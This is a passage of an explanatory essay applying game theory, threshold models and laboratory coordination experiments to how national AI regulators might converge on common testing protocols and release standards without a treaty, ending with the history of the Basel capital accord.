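Coordination games and assurance games have more than one equilibrium, and regulators can't tell from the payoffs alone which one to expect. They may come to expect one because a past solution stands out, an announcement reaches everybody, they watch one another join, or a large market leads companies to follow its rules everywhere. Any of these can produce a common standard without a bargain, but each fails under a fairly specific condition.

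### Precedents, drafts and round numbers

Regulators face their coordination problem again with every new model, whereas Schelling's respondents faced theirs only once. The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1969 how repetition turns a chance match into a rule, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how people act when the same coordination problem recurs. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and wants to follow it as long as the others do. David Hume had already shown in the eighteenth century that this requires no promise, using the example of two men in a rowing boat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts, they have to row in time to get anywhere, and they do so without any explicit agreement.

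In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. To resume the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because if both rang, neither got through. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. A rule that the person called, or the older of the two, should ring back would have worked nearly as well, but once enough people followed the existing rule, nobody had a reason to try another.

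The previous solution to a coordination problem stands out simply because it was used last time. Even a fictional precedent can have this effect. Lewis imagined two people who lose each other on the subway and both go to Charles Street because one had told the other a story in which people found each other there. A draft protocol can work the same way. Even if no government ever adopted it, it may be the only text that every institute has read, and therefore the one each expects the others to start from.

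Round numbers stand out for a different reason. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* distinguishes focal points that depend on payoffs, such as an equal split of a sum of money, from those that depend on labels, such as precedent. A 30-day access period is mostly the second kind. A regulator that proposed 27 days would have to explain why it didn't choose 26 or 28, while one that proposed 30 would face fewer questions. Which numbers seem round depends on how people count, though. An office that plans in weeks might settle on 28 days, and the compute threshold in California's frontier AI law, 10^26 operations, is round only in base ten.

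Lewis treated explicit agreement as only one way of producing the right expectations, and the agreement need not be binding. If two people tell each other that they intend to go to the same place tomorrow, both will go, even if each reserves the right to change plans, because each wants to be where the other is. A non-binding declaration may therefore be enough for a testing protocol, but not for a release condition that somebody would gain by breaking.

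Precedent fails when people can read it in two ways. If you called me yesterday and the line went dead, you may have called back. When I call you today and the line goes dead again, that precedent could mean that you call back or that whoever made the call does. The American access period has the same ambiguity. A foreign regulator that wanted to copy it could ask for 30 days of access before the first outside partner gets the model or before the public does, and could fairly claim to be following the American precedent either way. More cases help because usually only one reading fits all of them.

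Two rival standards can also both stand out. An American protocol is conspicuous because most frontier developers are American, and a European one because the Commission can fine companies. If each regulator is equally likely to find either one more obvious, two regulators will choose the same standard half the time, which is no better than choosing at random.

### Announcements that everyone hears

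A regulator that reads a published report learns its contents and also that every other regulator has read it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled how much this shared knowledge matters. In their model, many people each choose a number, wanting it to be close both to a true value that nobody knows exactly and to the numbers the others choose. Everyone sees the same public estimate of the true value, and each person also has a private estimate.

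Let r be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person puts on matching the others. Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β the precision of each private estimate. Precision is one divided by the variance. In equilibrium, each person gives the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)) and their private estimate the remaining weight.

For example, regulators might be deciding how many days of access they need to test a model properly. A published report estimates 30 days, one regulator's staff estimate 10, and the two estimates are equally precise. If that regulator didn't care what the others asked for, it would ask for 20 days. With r at 0.5 it asks for just over 23, and with r at 0.8 it asks for nearly 27, although it still thinks the right number is 20.

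The regulator moves towards 30 because the others have also seen the 30 but not its 10. It expects their average estimate to be 25, and it expects them to expect an average of 27.5. Each further step brings the figure closer to 30. If an official had given the same estimate to this regulator alone, the estimate would have been evidence only about testing.

Publicity also magnifies mistakes. Morris and Shin's formulas imply that when r is 0.75, a public estimate less than half as precise as the private ones leaves everybody further from the truth, on average, than no public estimate at all. They cite Australia's move from monthly to quarterly trade figures, made because noise in the monthly ones was unsettling financial markets. An institute that wants to publish preliminary results a few days after a model comes out faces the same choice. It should worry less than a central bank, however,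 because Morris and Shin's measure of welfare gives no value to matching as such, and regulators gain from comparable results.

Private evidence also becomes less valuable to the institute that collects it, which seems a more serious problem for AI. An institute that expects to follow the published figure anyway has less reason to pay for its own tests. This is another way that one or two institutes could end up testing for everyone.

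An announcement that regulators don't trust has little effect, because distrust means a low α in the formula. If regulators think a published figure is a twentieth as precise as their own, they give it a weight of 9% when r is 0.5. They may well discount figures from a government that is openly trying to make its own standards dominant.

### Private doubts

Public information matters most in assurance games, because without it even very small doubts can rule out the better equilibrium. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved this for two-player, two-option global games, where each player sees the payoffs with a small private error.

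*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes a simple case in which two players decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. When both know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

Now suppose each player sees θ with a small error. A player whose reading is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. A player whose reading is barely above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's reading is below 0, so this player expects to lose by investing and also stays out. Players with slightly higher readings then stay out for the same reason, and so on upwards. The same argument works downwards from 1, above which investing is worthwhile whatever the other does. The two arguments meet at 1/2, leaving a single equilibrium in which players invest only if their reading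 is above 1/2. This holds however small the errors are. If θ is 0.4 and both players have readings very close to it, both stay out, though each would have gained 0.4 if both had invested.

The surviving option is the risk-dominant one, which is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. In the assurance game between strict and lax regulators, a regulator with this belief expects a payoff of 2 from being strict and 2.5 from being lax. Small private doubts therefore favour laxity, which is safer for the regulator but not for the public, even though both regulators prefer the outcome in which both are strict.

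This makes the trade penalty of 2 from the previous section look too small. Strictness would be risk-dominant only if the penalty were more than 3, which would lower the payoff for being lax alone from 5 to below 2.

The argument requires some chance that a model is so dangerous that a regulator does best to be strict even if no other regulator is, and some chance that it is so harmless that a regulator does best to be lax whatever the others do. Both seem realistic for a new frontier model. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that with more players and options, a single outcome still survives as the errors shrink, but which one may depend on the fine details of the errors. With ten regulators and several degrees of strictness, nobody could be sure of predicting the outcome from the payoffs alone.

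Morris and Shin show that several equilibria return when public information is precise enough compared with private information. Regulators can then once again expect one another to be strict, but they can equally well expect one another to be lax, so a public announcement has to point to the strict standard as well as describe the danger.

### Ten regulators who watch one another

The models so far assume that all regulators choose at the same time, which requires a lot of trust between them when there are many. Suppose one lax regulator out of ten is enough to cancel the benefit of strictness, and each of the other nine is 95% likely to be strict, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine are strict is only 63%, just below the two-thirds required in the assurance game. If regulators move one after another, each can see who has already joined.

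*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a model of how people decide whether to join a riot. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must have joined before that person does. At that point the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. The same model applies to regulators deciding whether to adopt a standard.

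In a threshold model, each regulator adopts a standard once a certain number of others have. If ten regulators have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the one with threshold 0 adopts the standard alone. That is enough for the one with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the one with threshold 2, and eventually all ten adopt. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but no one would follow the first regulator, because each of the others would be waiting for at least two to go first.

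| Thresholds of the ten regulators | Number that adopt |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

In general, everyone joins only if, for every number L from 0 up to one less than the size of the group, more than L members have a threshold of L or lower (Macy and Evtushenko 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). The cascade stops at the lowest L where this condition fails. With the raised threshold, the condition fails at L = 1 because only one regulator has a threshold of 1 or lower.

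A gap near the start therefore prevents far more adoptions than one near the end. Raising a threshold from 8 to 9 loses two adopters, while raising one from 1 to 2 loses nine. A government trying to spread a standard should find a second adopter, and probably a third, before it tries to win over the most reluctant, because a first adopter alone won't bring in a regulator that needs to see two.

In the last row of the table, ten keen regulators all wait for somebody else to begin. Granovetter's warning against inferring what people want from what a group does applies here. If one country adopts a testing protocol and no others follow, commentators will probably conclude that the others rejected it, even though most of them might have joined if a few more countries had already done so.

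Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes join before enough others have joined to meet their threshold, or fail to join once enough have. They found that a little of this randomness can carry a cascade past gaps that would otherwise stop it. At the lower of two noise levels they use, each of the two regulators with threshold 2 would have about a 12% chance in each round of joining after only one other. For a government, the random element might be a new minister or a scandal. But the effect is much stronger in large groups, and ten regulators is a small group.

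Randomness can also make members leave. In the chain from 0 to 9, each regulator has exactly as many others before it as its threshold requires. If the pioneer drops out for good after an election, the regulator with threshold 9 sees only eight others and leaves, then the one with threshold 8 sees only seven and leaves, and so on until none remain. Real regulators would probably be slower to leave, because by then they have trained staff and written rules. Still, a standard with several early adopters is safer than one that began with a single adopter.

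### The pull of a large market

Granovetter's model gives every member equal weight, but one regulator with a very large market can matter more than several small ones. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of European Union rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". A company that changes its product for European customers may find it cheapest to sell the same product everywhere, and other governments then find that the companies they regulate already comply with the European rules.

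Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, build on Bradford's work and name five conditions that make the effect likely:

- The market is large, and multinational companies supply much of it.
- The rule is stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect.
- The regulator has the expertise to write a workable rule and the capacity to enforce it.
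- Customers and suppliers don't react strongly to the higher cost or lower quality that the rule may bring.
- Making two versions of the product costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. A company that decides to stay in Europe then compares what it would lose by selling the European version elsewhere with what it would cost to maintain a second version. If it would lose $5 million and a second version would cost $8 million, it sells one product everywhere. If the second version would cost only $2 million, it sells both, and the European rule affects only the European version. Siegmann and Anderljung expect the second version to be expensive when compliance requires "early forking", a change to a fundamental feature early in development, because the company must then maintain two sets of technology in parallel.

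By this test, evaluation results should spread easily to other countries, because sending an existing file to a second regulator costs almost nothing. A safety property trained into the model should spread fairly easily too, because training a frontier model twice is very expensive. A filter that blocks certain requests from European users is cheap to confine to Europe. A waiting period is even cheaper to confine, since the company can launch elsewhere first.

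A waiting period has a wider effect if it comes before release to anyone. Under the American arrangement, if a developer holds its model back for 30 days while government testers examine it, customers in Paris and Seoul wait too. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would not pass stricter legislation than the EU. They may still be right about legislation, but a developer's voluntary delay can extend to other countries without it.

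Governments may also copy the rule itself, for any of four reasons that Siegmann and Anderljung describe. They may admire the European text, or encounter it in international bodies that the EU has lobbied. The EU may make trade easier for countries that adopt the rule. Companies that already comply may press their own governments for the same rule, so that local competitors bear the cost too. Siegmann and Anderljung expected more copying in China than by the US federal government, because China had already used European laws on data protection, chemicals and hazardous substances as models.

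They wrote before the EU had finished the AI Act and focused mainly on uses of AI that the draft called high-risk, such as medical devices and managing workers. Their cost comparison applies more easily to frontier models than their individual forecasts do.

### Simple lines and arbitrary ones

People who want a common limit on AI disagree about what kind of limit can be a focal point. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an online essay on policy for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), argues for very simple ones. Ideas change as they pass from person to person, partly because people bend them to suit themselves. "Shut it all down" survives this because anyone who hears a garbled version can work out the original. A policy of shutting down only if certain evidence appears has too many parts that people can alter. A compute threshold has only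 one such part, the number, but supporters can't easily explain why it shouldn't be ten times higher.

The usual reply is that an arbitrary line works if everybody knows it. Nuclear regulators aim to keep serious core damage below about one event per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and they could have picked a figure twice as high. Lewis's account supports this reply. *Convention for One Thought* points out that a convention is arbitrary by definition, in that it could have been otherwise. The essay on Schelling points also partly concedes this, since it allows that a number can eventually become a focal point.

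The remaining disagreement is about how a number becomes well known and whether it stays fixed. Lewis required a convention to be common knowledge, and Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, objects that almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. This objection matters for a campaign that needs millions of supporters, and gives it good reason to use short slogans. It matters much less for a dozen institutes whose staff meet several times a year and can read a 60-page protocol.

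The essay's argument about drift is stronger. Schelling's example was a retreating army that reaches a river. Both sides expect it to stand there, because if it gives up the river there is no other obvious place to stop. A 30-day access period is a similar stopping point, though a weaker one. Once a regulator accepts 27 days for one company, the next company can ask for 24, and no number below 30 is an obvious place to refuse further cuts.

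Sharpness matters more than simplicity in a standard. A standard is sharp if two people can agree on whether someone has crossed the line. A ban on releasing models that "substantially help" someone build a weapon is simple, but two regulators could both adopt it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. A threshold of 10^26 operations is harder to explain to a voter but much easier to apply. For regulators, a sharp line is the better focal point even if it is arbitrary, provided that they publish it and refuse the first request for an exception.

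### Can a bad standard last?

A convention can persist even when everyone would prefer a different one. Suppose ten regulators use an old protocol, and each gains 3 for every other regulator whose results it can compare with its own. A better protocol would be worth 4 per partner. Each regulator now gets 27 and would get 36 if all ten changed, but one that changed alone would get 0. Changing pays only when at least four of the other nine have done so. Every regulator therefore has a threshold of 4, and the old protocol stays because none has a threshold of 0 and would change first. If five changed together, each of them would fall from 27 to 16 at first, but the other five would then gain by following.

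Publicity can make this worse. Each institute may have private evidence that the shared test misses something important, but because they all give the public standard extra weight, their actions don't reveal that evidence. An outsider would see ten institutes using the test and count ten endorsements.

Early copying is another danger. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required that the data used to train high-risk systems be "free of errors and complete", which is nearly impossible for any large dataset. In early 2022 the French presidency of the EU Council proposed requiring this only to "the best extent possible". A country that had already copied the draft would have had the stricter requirement in its own law. Siegmann and Anderljung note that governments sometimes imitate EU rules before anyone knows how well they work.

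Tests are probably easier to replace than legal thresholds. An institute can run an old test and a new one side by side for a year if it is willing to pay for both, whereas a driver can't use both sides of the road. Tests also become less useful to regulators once every new model passes them. A legal threshold stays in place until a legislature changes it, and companies just below it will argue against changing it.

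In either case, regulators need a way to change standards together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single morning in 1967, which worked because the government had announced the date well in advance. No government can set the date for all the others, but regulators could write a review date into a protocol when they adopt it, before any of them knows whose test will need replacing.

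## Laboratory experiments on focal points and thresholds

The formal models assume that people notice the same things and can work out what others will do. Economists have tested both assumptions, mostly by paying students small sums to play coordination games at computers. Experimenters can change one condition at a time, such as group size or whether anyone may send a message, whereas many conditions change at once in real negotiations.

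### Matching when every option pays the same

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked British students questions with many possible answers, such as naming a flower. Some students could give any answer they liked, while others had a financial incentive to match the answer of a partner they couldn't see. About a third of those who answered freely named the rose, as did about two-thirds of those trying to match. Two strangers would therefore both name the rose about one time in nine if they answered freely, and about four times in nine if they were trying to match.

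The students evidently asked themselves what other people would say, and later experiments support this. Bardsley and colleagues (2010) gave multiple-choice questions to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, who had to pick any answer, guess a partner's pick, or try to match it. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues reanalysed the answers in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) and found that when the Amsterdam participants tried to match, they chose different kinds of option and matched more often. They also found that language models from the same family matched one another considerably better than a mixed set did. If several institutes draft their protocols with the same model, its habits could become an unintended focal point.

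These results are relevant to test details that no institute cares much about, such as the number of attempts or the format of a report. But people who can't talk to each other fail to coordinate fairly often, even when their interests agree completely. In a game with two options labelled X and Y and equal payoffs, 76% of players chose X, so two players picked at random would match only 64% of the time.

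### When one option pays one side slightly more

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, varied the payoffs while keeping the labels the same. They asked students to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower, the tallest building in Chicago, and a less famous skyscraper, with a prize only if a partner chose the same one. When both buildings paid each player $100, 90% of 60 students chose the Sears Tower. When one building paid $101 to one player and the other paid $101 to the partner, with the other payoffs still $100, only 60% of 99 students chose the Sears Tower. If both players chose it at these rates, their chance of matching would fall from 82% to 52%, about the same as if each had tossed a coin.

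Crawford and colleagues also ran the X and Y game with unequal payoffs. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of this literature, gives the results:

| Payoffs to the two players when they match | Players who chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

Players failed to coordinate most often when the difference between the two payoffs was smallest. When the difference was only ten cents, the players who would earn more from X chose it less often than their partners did, so both sides tended to choose the option that favoured the other. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. Both patterns led to mismatched choices.

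Regulators who each have their own protocol are in this position. In the distributional conflict with payoffs of 3 and 2, theory predicted that two regulators with no cue would match 48% of the time. The students in Crawford's experiment had a cue and did no better. Even a small stake in the outcome can spoil a focal point, and a government may have enough of one if its own institute's name is on the test.

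When payoffs are unequal, however, one player gets less than the other and the players disagree about which option is better. In *The pizza night game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated these problems in an experiment with 200 students at the University of East Anglia. Each pair saw a grid with a base at either end and two discs worth money. The players claimed discs without seeing each other's claims. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games each player had one disc nearer to their base, so the obvious rule was to take the nearer disc.

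The title refers to a couple who have agreed to meet for pizza but not at which of two pizzerias. She enjoys pizza more than he does, wherever they go, so the gains are unequal, but neither of them has a reason to prefer one restaurant. The corresponding game with discs might give one player £17 and the other £4 whichever discs they took. Isoni and colleagues calculated how often randomly matched players would agree:

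| Game | One disc nearer to each player | No such cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 80% | 46% |
| Unequal gains, no disagreement about the options | 73% | 44% |
| Unequal gains, each player prefers a different option | 51% | 38% |

The students accepted unequal shares with little trouble. Coordination suffered mostly because they knew that the other option would have been better for them. For regulators, this suggests that a standard can spread even if it benefits one country more than others, provided the others have no rival standard of their own. An institute that wants others to adopt its test should therefore publish it before they have built their own.

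The disc games also gave better results than the X and Y games, even when the players' interests conflicted. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) measured the average share of the available money that players would collect. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, players collected 65% of the money if each had a disc nearby, against 49% without that cue. At 8 and 3 the figures were 51% and 46%, and at 10 and 1 the cue made almost no difference. In this setting, focal points therefore helped players coordinate when the conflict of interest was mild, but not when it was severe.

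The difference between the two designs may matter in practice, because choosing one protocol for everybody resembles the X and Y game, while dividing up work resembles the game with discs. For example, Britain could lead on cyber tests because it already has the simulated networks, and Japan could lead on tests in Japanese. Each would get something, and existing expertise would serve as the cue, as a disc's nearness to a player did in the experiment. Isoni and colleagues also ran games with four and eight discs, in which cues again raised the rate of agreement substantially, so governments might do better to settle several tests together than to fight over one.

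A cue can also point to the worse option. In the pizza night experiment, players agreed 77% of the time when one option was better for both of them and neither disc was nearer. Agreement fell to 65% when the near discs pointed to the worse option. Most players still chose the better option, but the drop suggests that a conspicuous, inferior protocol can make it harder to agree on a better one.

An equal compromise is often a focal point in itself. The review describes an experiment in which Jackson and Xing (2014) offered pairs of Americans and Indians three options, two that favoured one player and one that paid both the same. When no option was highlighted, players most often chose the equal one. Indians were more likely than Americans to choose a highlighted option that favoured one side, while Americans responded more when the equal option was highlighted. A compromise that seems obvious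 to American negotiators may therefore be less obvious to Indian negotiators.

People can also disagree about what counts as equal. Roth and Murnighan (1982) had players divide 100 lottery points, each worth a 1% chance of a prize, when one player's prize was bigger. If the player with the smaller prize didn't know both prizes' values, agreements tended towards 50 points each. If that player did know them, agreements tended towards equal expected winnings, which gives that player more points. A 30-day access period is equal in the way that 50 points each is, but it is a heavier burden on a country whose companies release a new model every two months than on one whose companies release a model every two years.

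### Messages that bind nobody

Most of these experiments barred players from talking, while regulators can announce what they intend to do. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993) that the review describes, matching on one option gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and matching on the other reversed those amounts. Without messages, pairs reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time. When only the first player could send a non-binding message, they reached it 96% of the time. When there were no messages but the second player knew that the first had already chosen, without seeing the choice, they reached it 62% of the time.

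A regulator that announces its testing protocol first may therefore get others to adopt it without any power to enforce it, like the leader in Morrow's model. However, messages worked so well in this experiment because only one player could send them. In an earlier experiment, the same team found that messages helped far less when both players sent them at once, which is closer to what happens when the US and the EU each promote their own standard.

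A third party can help players coordinate by suggesting an outcome. McAdams and Nadler (2005), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had people play a hawk-dove game, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other yields, but both do worst if both stand firm. A non-binding message that named one of the equilibria made players more likely to reach it, even though that equilibrium disadvantaged one of them. The message had this effect whether it came from another participant or from a random mechanical device. The network of institutes, or a standards body with no legal powers, might settle a dispute over protocols in the same way. But the experiment does not show whether a message works when one side suspects the messenger of favouring the other.

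Arbitrary cues matter less when players can negotiate fully. In 2014, Isoni and colleagues ran a version of the disc game that gave players 90 seconds to see each other's claims and change their own. Players rarely left money unclaimed, and they then tried to keep the shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs mattered mainly when several divisions met those standards equally well, and in those cases it influenced who got the larger share. Governments negotiating a protocol will probably argue about cost and fairness first and let precedent decide whatever is left.

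### Groups as strict as their weakest member

Most of these games have two players, but NAAIMES has more members, and adding players can completely change the result. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) showed this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* with groups of about 15 students. In every round, each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest choice in the group, minus $0.10 times their own.

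If everybody chose 7, each got $1.30, and if everybody chose 1, each got $0.70. Any number is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it. But a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. Few students started at 1, yet within a few rounds the lowest choice in every large group was 1, and by the tenth round most students chose it. When the researchers put students into pairs that stayed together, nearly all the pairs reached 7.

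As with the ten regulators considered earlier, the more members a group has, the more each must trust the others. If everyone else will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 partners choosing independently must be about 95% likely to.

Release conditions resemble this game when the danger crosses borders. If one of ten countries lets a developer publish the weights of a model that helps people attack hospitals, strict rules in the other nine do little to protect their hospitals. The comparison is weaker for a paid service that a company can block country by country, because a strict regulator can still protect its own public from some of the harm.

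Large groups can still coordinate well if they start small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) began with pairs and gradually added members who could see how earlier rounds had gone. Some groups grew to 12 while keeping their effort well above the minimum, whereas groups that began with 12 fell to the minimum. This supports starting a strict release standard with two or three governments that trust each other and admitting others once there is a record for them to see, rather than inviting every member of a network to adopt it on the same day.

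### A danger line that nobody can place

Regulators may agree that a disaster is possible without knowing how much caution would prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation among 400 students in Germany, divided into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

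When the students know that the threshold is 150, it is an equilibrium for each of them to buy 15 chips. Those chips cost each student €6, so a student who bought fewer while the others bought 15 would save at most €6 and lose €15. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to buy any chips, so the students still have to trust one another.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Once the group has bought 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from this, plus the usual €0.05, but pays €1 for the chip. For the group, the chip is worth ten times €0.20, or €2. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to buy 200 chips but each member would do best to leave the buying to others.

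The students behaved much as this analysis predicts. Of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss, eight avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, a single student caused the failure by buying far fewer chips than promised. When the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the disaster. When the threshold was uncertain, groups bought 77 chips on average, fewer than the lowest possible threshold, and none avoided the disaster.

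The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, one more expensive chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the €1 cost only when w is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges of different widths:

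| Where the threshold could lie | Groups out of ten that made certain of avoiding the disaster | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The results in the top and bottom rows are the same as those from 2012, apparently because they come from the same groups. The new evidence is in the three rows between them, and it fits the theory well. Four groups made themselves safe when the range was 10 chips, but none did when it was widened to 20.

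The experiments give reason to be cautious about declarations. Students could make the same kind of pledge in every version, but whether they kept it depended mostly on whether doing so was in their interest. Pledges helped them coordinate when they knew the threshold, but when it could lie anywhere in a wide range, students used pledges to encourage others to pay. A declaration by ten governments that they will all hold back dangerous models could serve either purpose, and readers won't be able to tell which from the text alone.

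Later experiments are more realistic because they repeat the game over several rounds, and their results are less bleak. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and put them into groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each person could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund and saw what the others had paid. If the fund ended below a threshold, the group's members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

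Nine of the ten groups reached $120 when the threshold was known, but only three did when it was uncertain. The average payment fell only from $119 to $101, however. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a fully cooperative group facing that much uncertainty should have paid about $107, because complete safety would have cost everything it had. So the groups came close to the best joint plan, even though that plan left them more likely than not to suffer the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, by contrast, bought 77 chips when they should have bought 200.

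Hurlstone, White and Newell found a similar pattern in an experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the average threshold was half the group's money, uncertainty had no significant effect on payments. When it was three-quarters, uncertainty lowered payments, though they remained consistent with the best joint plan. The damage to cooperation therefore seems to depend on how demanding the target is and whether members can watch one another, as well as on uncertainty.

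Information about the threshold can help if it is precise enough. Halfway through the 2025 experiment, some groups were told that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and four out of ten reached $120. Others were told that it lay between $108 and $132, and seven out of ten reached $120. With so few groups, the difference between these seven and the three that succeeded without a warning could still be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the more precise warning reached $132, the amount certain to meet the threshold.

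Regulators similarly don't know how capable a model can become before releasing it would be disastrous. A compute threshold marks a legal line rather than that danger point. Fear of crossing the threshold restrained the students only because they would lose €15 if they did. A developer that crosses an arbitrary legal line faces no penalty unless a government imposes one, so the line can be an excellent focal point without deterring anyone. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the natural penalty is too uncertain, governments need to impose their own, such as trade restrictions.

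### From students to agencies

Students playing for a few pounds may take less care than officials deciding about a national industry, but higher stakes don't seem to solve the main problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, repeated Crawford's design with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large. Larger sums made players more likely to choose the conspicuous option when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. Even triple a $5 prize is far smaller than the stakes in frontier AI. Some of the skyscraper results are even weaker evidence about incentives, because the instructions Crawford and colleagues published asked students only to imagine playing.

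In Sitzia and Zheng (2019), two-person teams playing some of these games chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were nearly equal. This is mildly encouraging for regulators, who decide in committees and have time to ask what other committees will think.

Answering to others may have the opposite effect. Iris and colleagues (2015) had teams elect delegates to play a threshold game for them. Delegates contributed slightly less than people who played for themselves, and even less when teammates could send them suggestions, because they tended to follow the least ambitious suggestion. A minister advised by both a safety institute and a trade department might also follow the less ambitious advice.

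Perhaps the most artificial feature of these experiments is that players usually know exactly what every outcome is worth to everybody. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told players only their own payoffs, to test whether people coordinate better when they can't see a conflict of interest to fight over. The players still went for the more valuable disc, although this couldn't help them coordinate, and they took the near disc even less often than players who knew they were in conflict. Regulators who keep their interests and benchmarks secret should therefore expect to match less often than the students did.

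## How regulators in other fields converged without a treaty

Bank supervisors, drug regulators, embryologists and arms exporters have all maintained common rules for decades without a binding treaty. Accountants tried too, and got about halfway to common rules. These cases are harder to interpret than a laboratory experiment because nobody could repeat them with one condition changed, but the stakes were real and the rules were in use long enough for failures to show.

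### The 8% capital ratio

In July 1988 the Basel Committee, which then brought together central banks and bank supervisors from the Group of Ten (G10) rich countries and Luxembourg, agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors lost anything. *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel Accord, set the weights at 100% for a loan to a company, 50% for a home mortgage and zero for a loan to a rich country's government, so a bank needed $8 of capital for $100 lent to a company, $4 for a $100 mortgage and none for $100 lent to such a government. The Accord had no legal force, so each country had to put it into effect through its own rules.

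The G10's bank capital standard began with American and British regulators. American officials, worried by the savings and loan crisis at home, talked to the Bank of England for three months, and the two sides published a joint scheme in January 1987. It weighted assets by risk, which was already British practice but new to the United States, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the notice announcing the scheme, expressed the hope that Japan and the rest of the G10 would follow. The G10 had its own draft by December.

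Scholars disagree about why the others followed so quickly. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, presents the Accord as the answer to a shared problem. Its *History of the Basel Committee* says the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made supervisors fear that banks' capital was shrinking as their risks grew, and that a broad consensus formed on how to measure both. Oatley and Nabors reject this account in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998). They argue that American politicians had a domestic problem to solve, wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and got agreement only after using the power of American financial markets to rule out the status quo.

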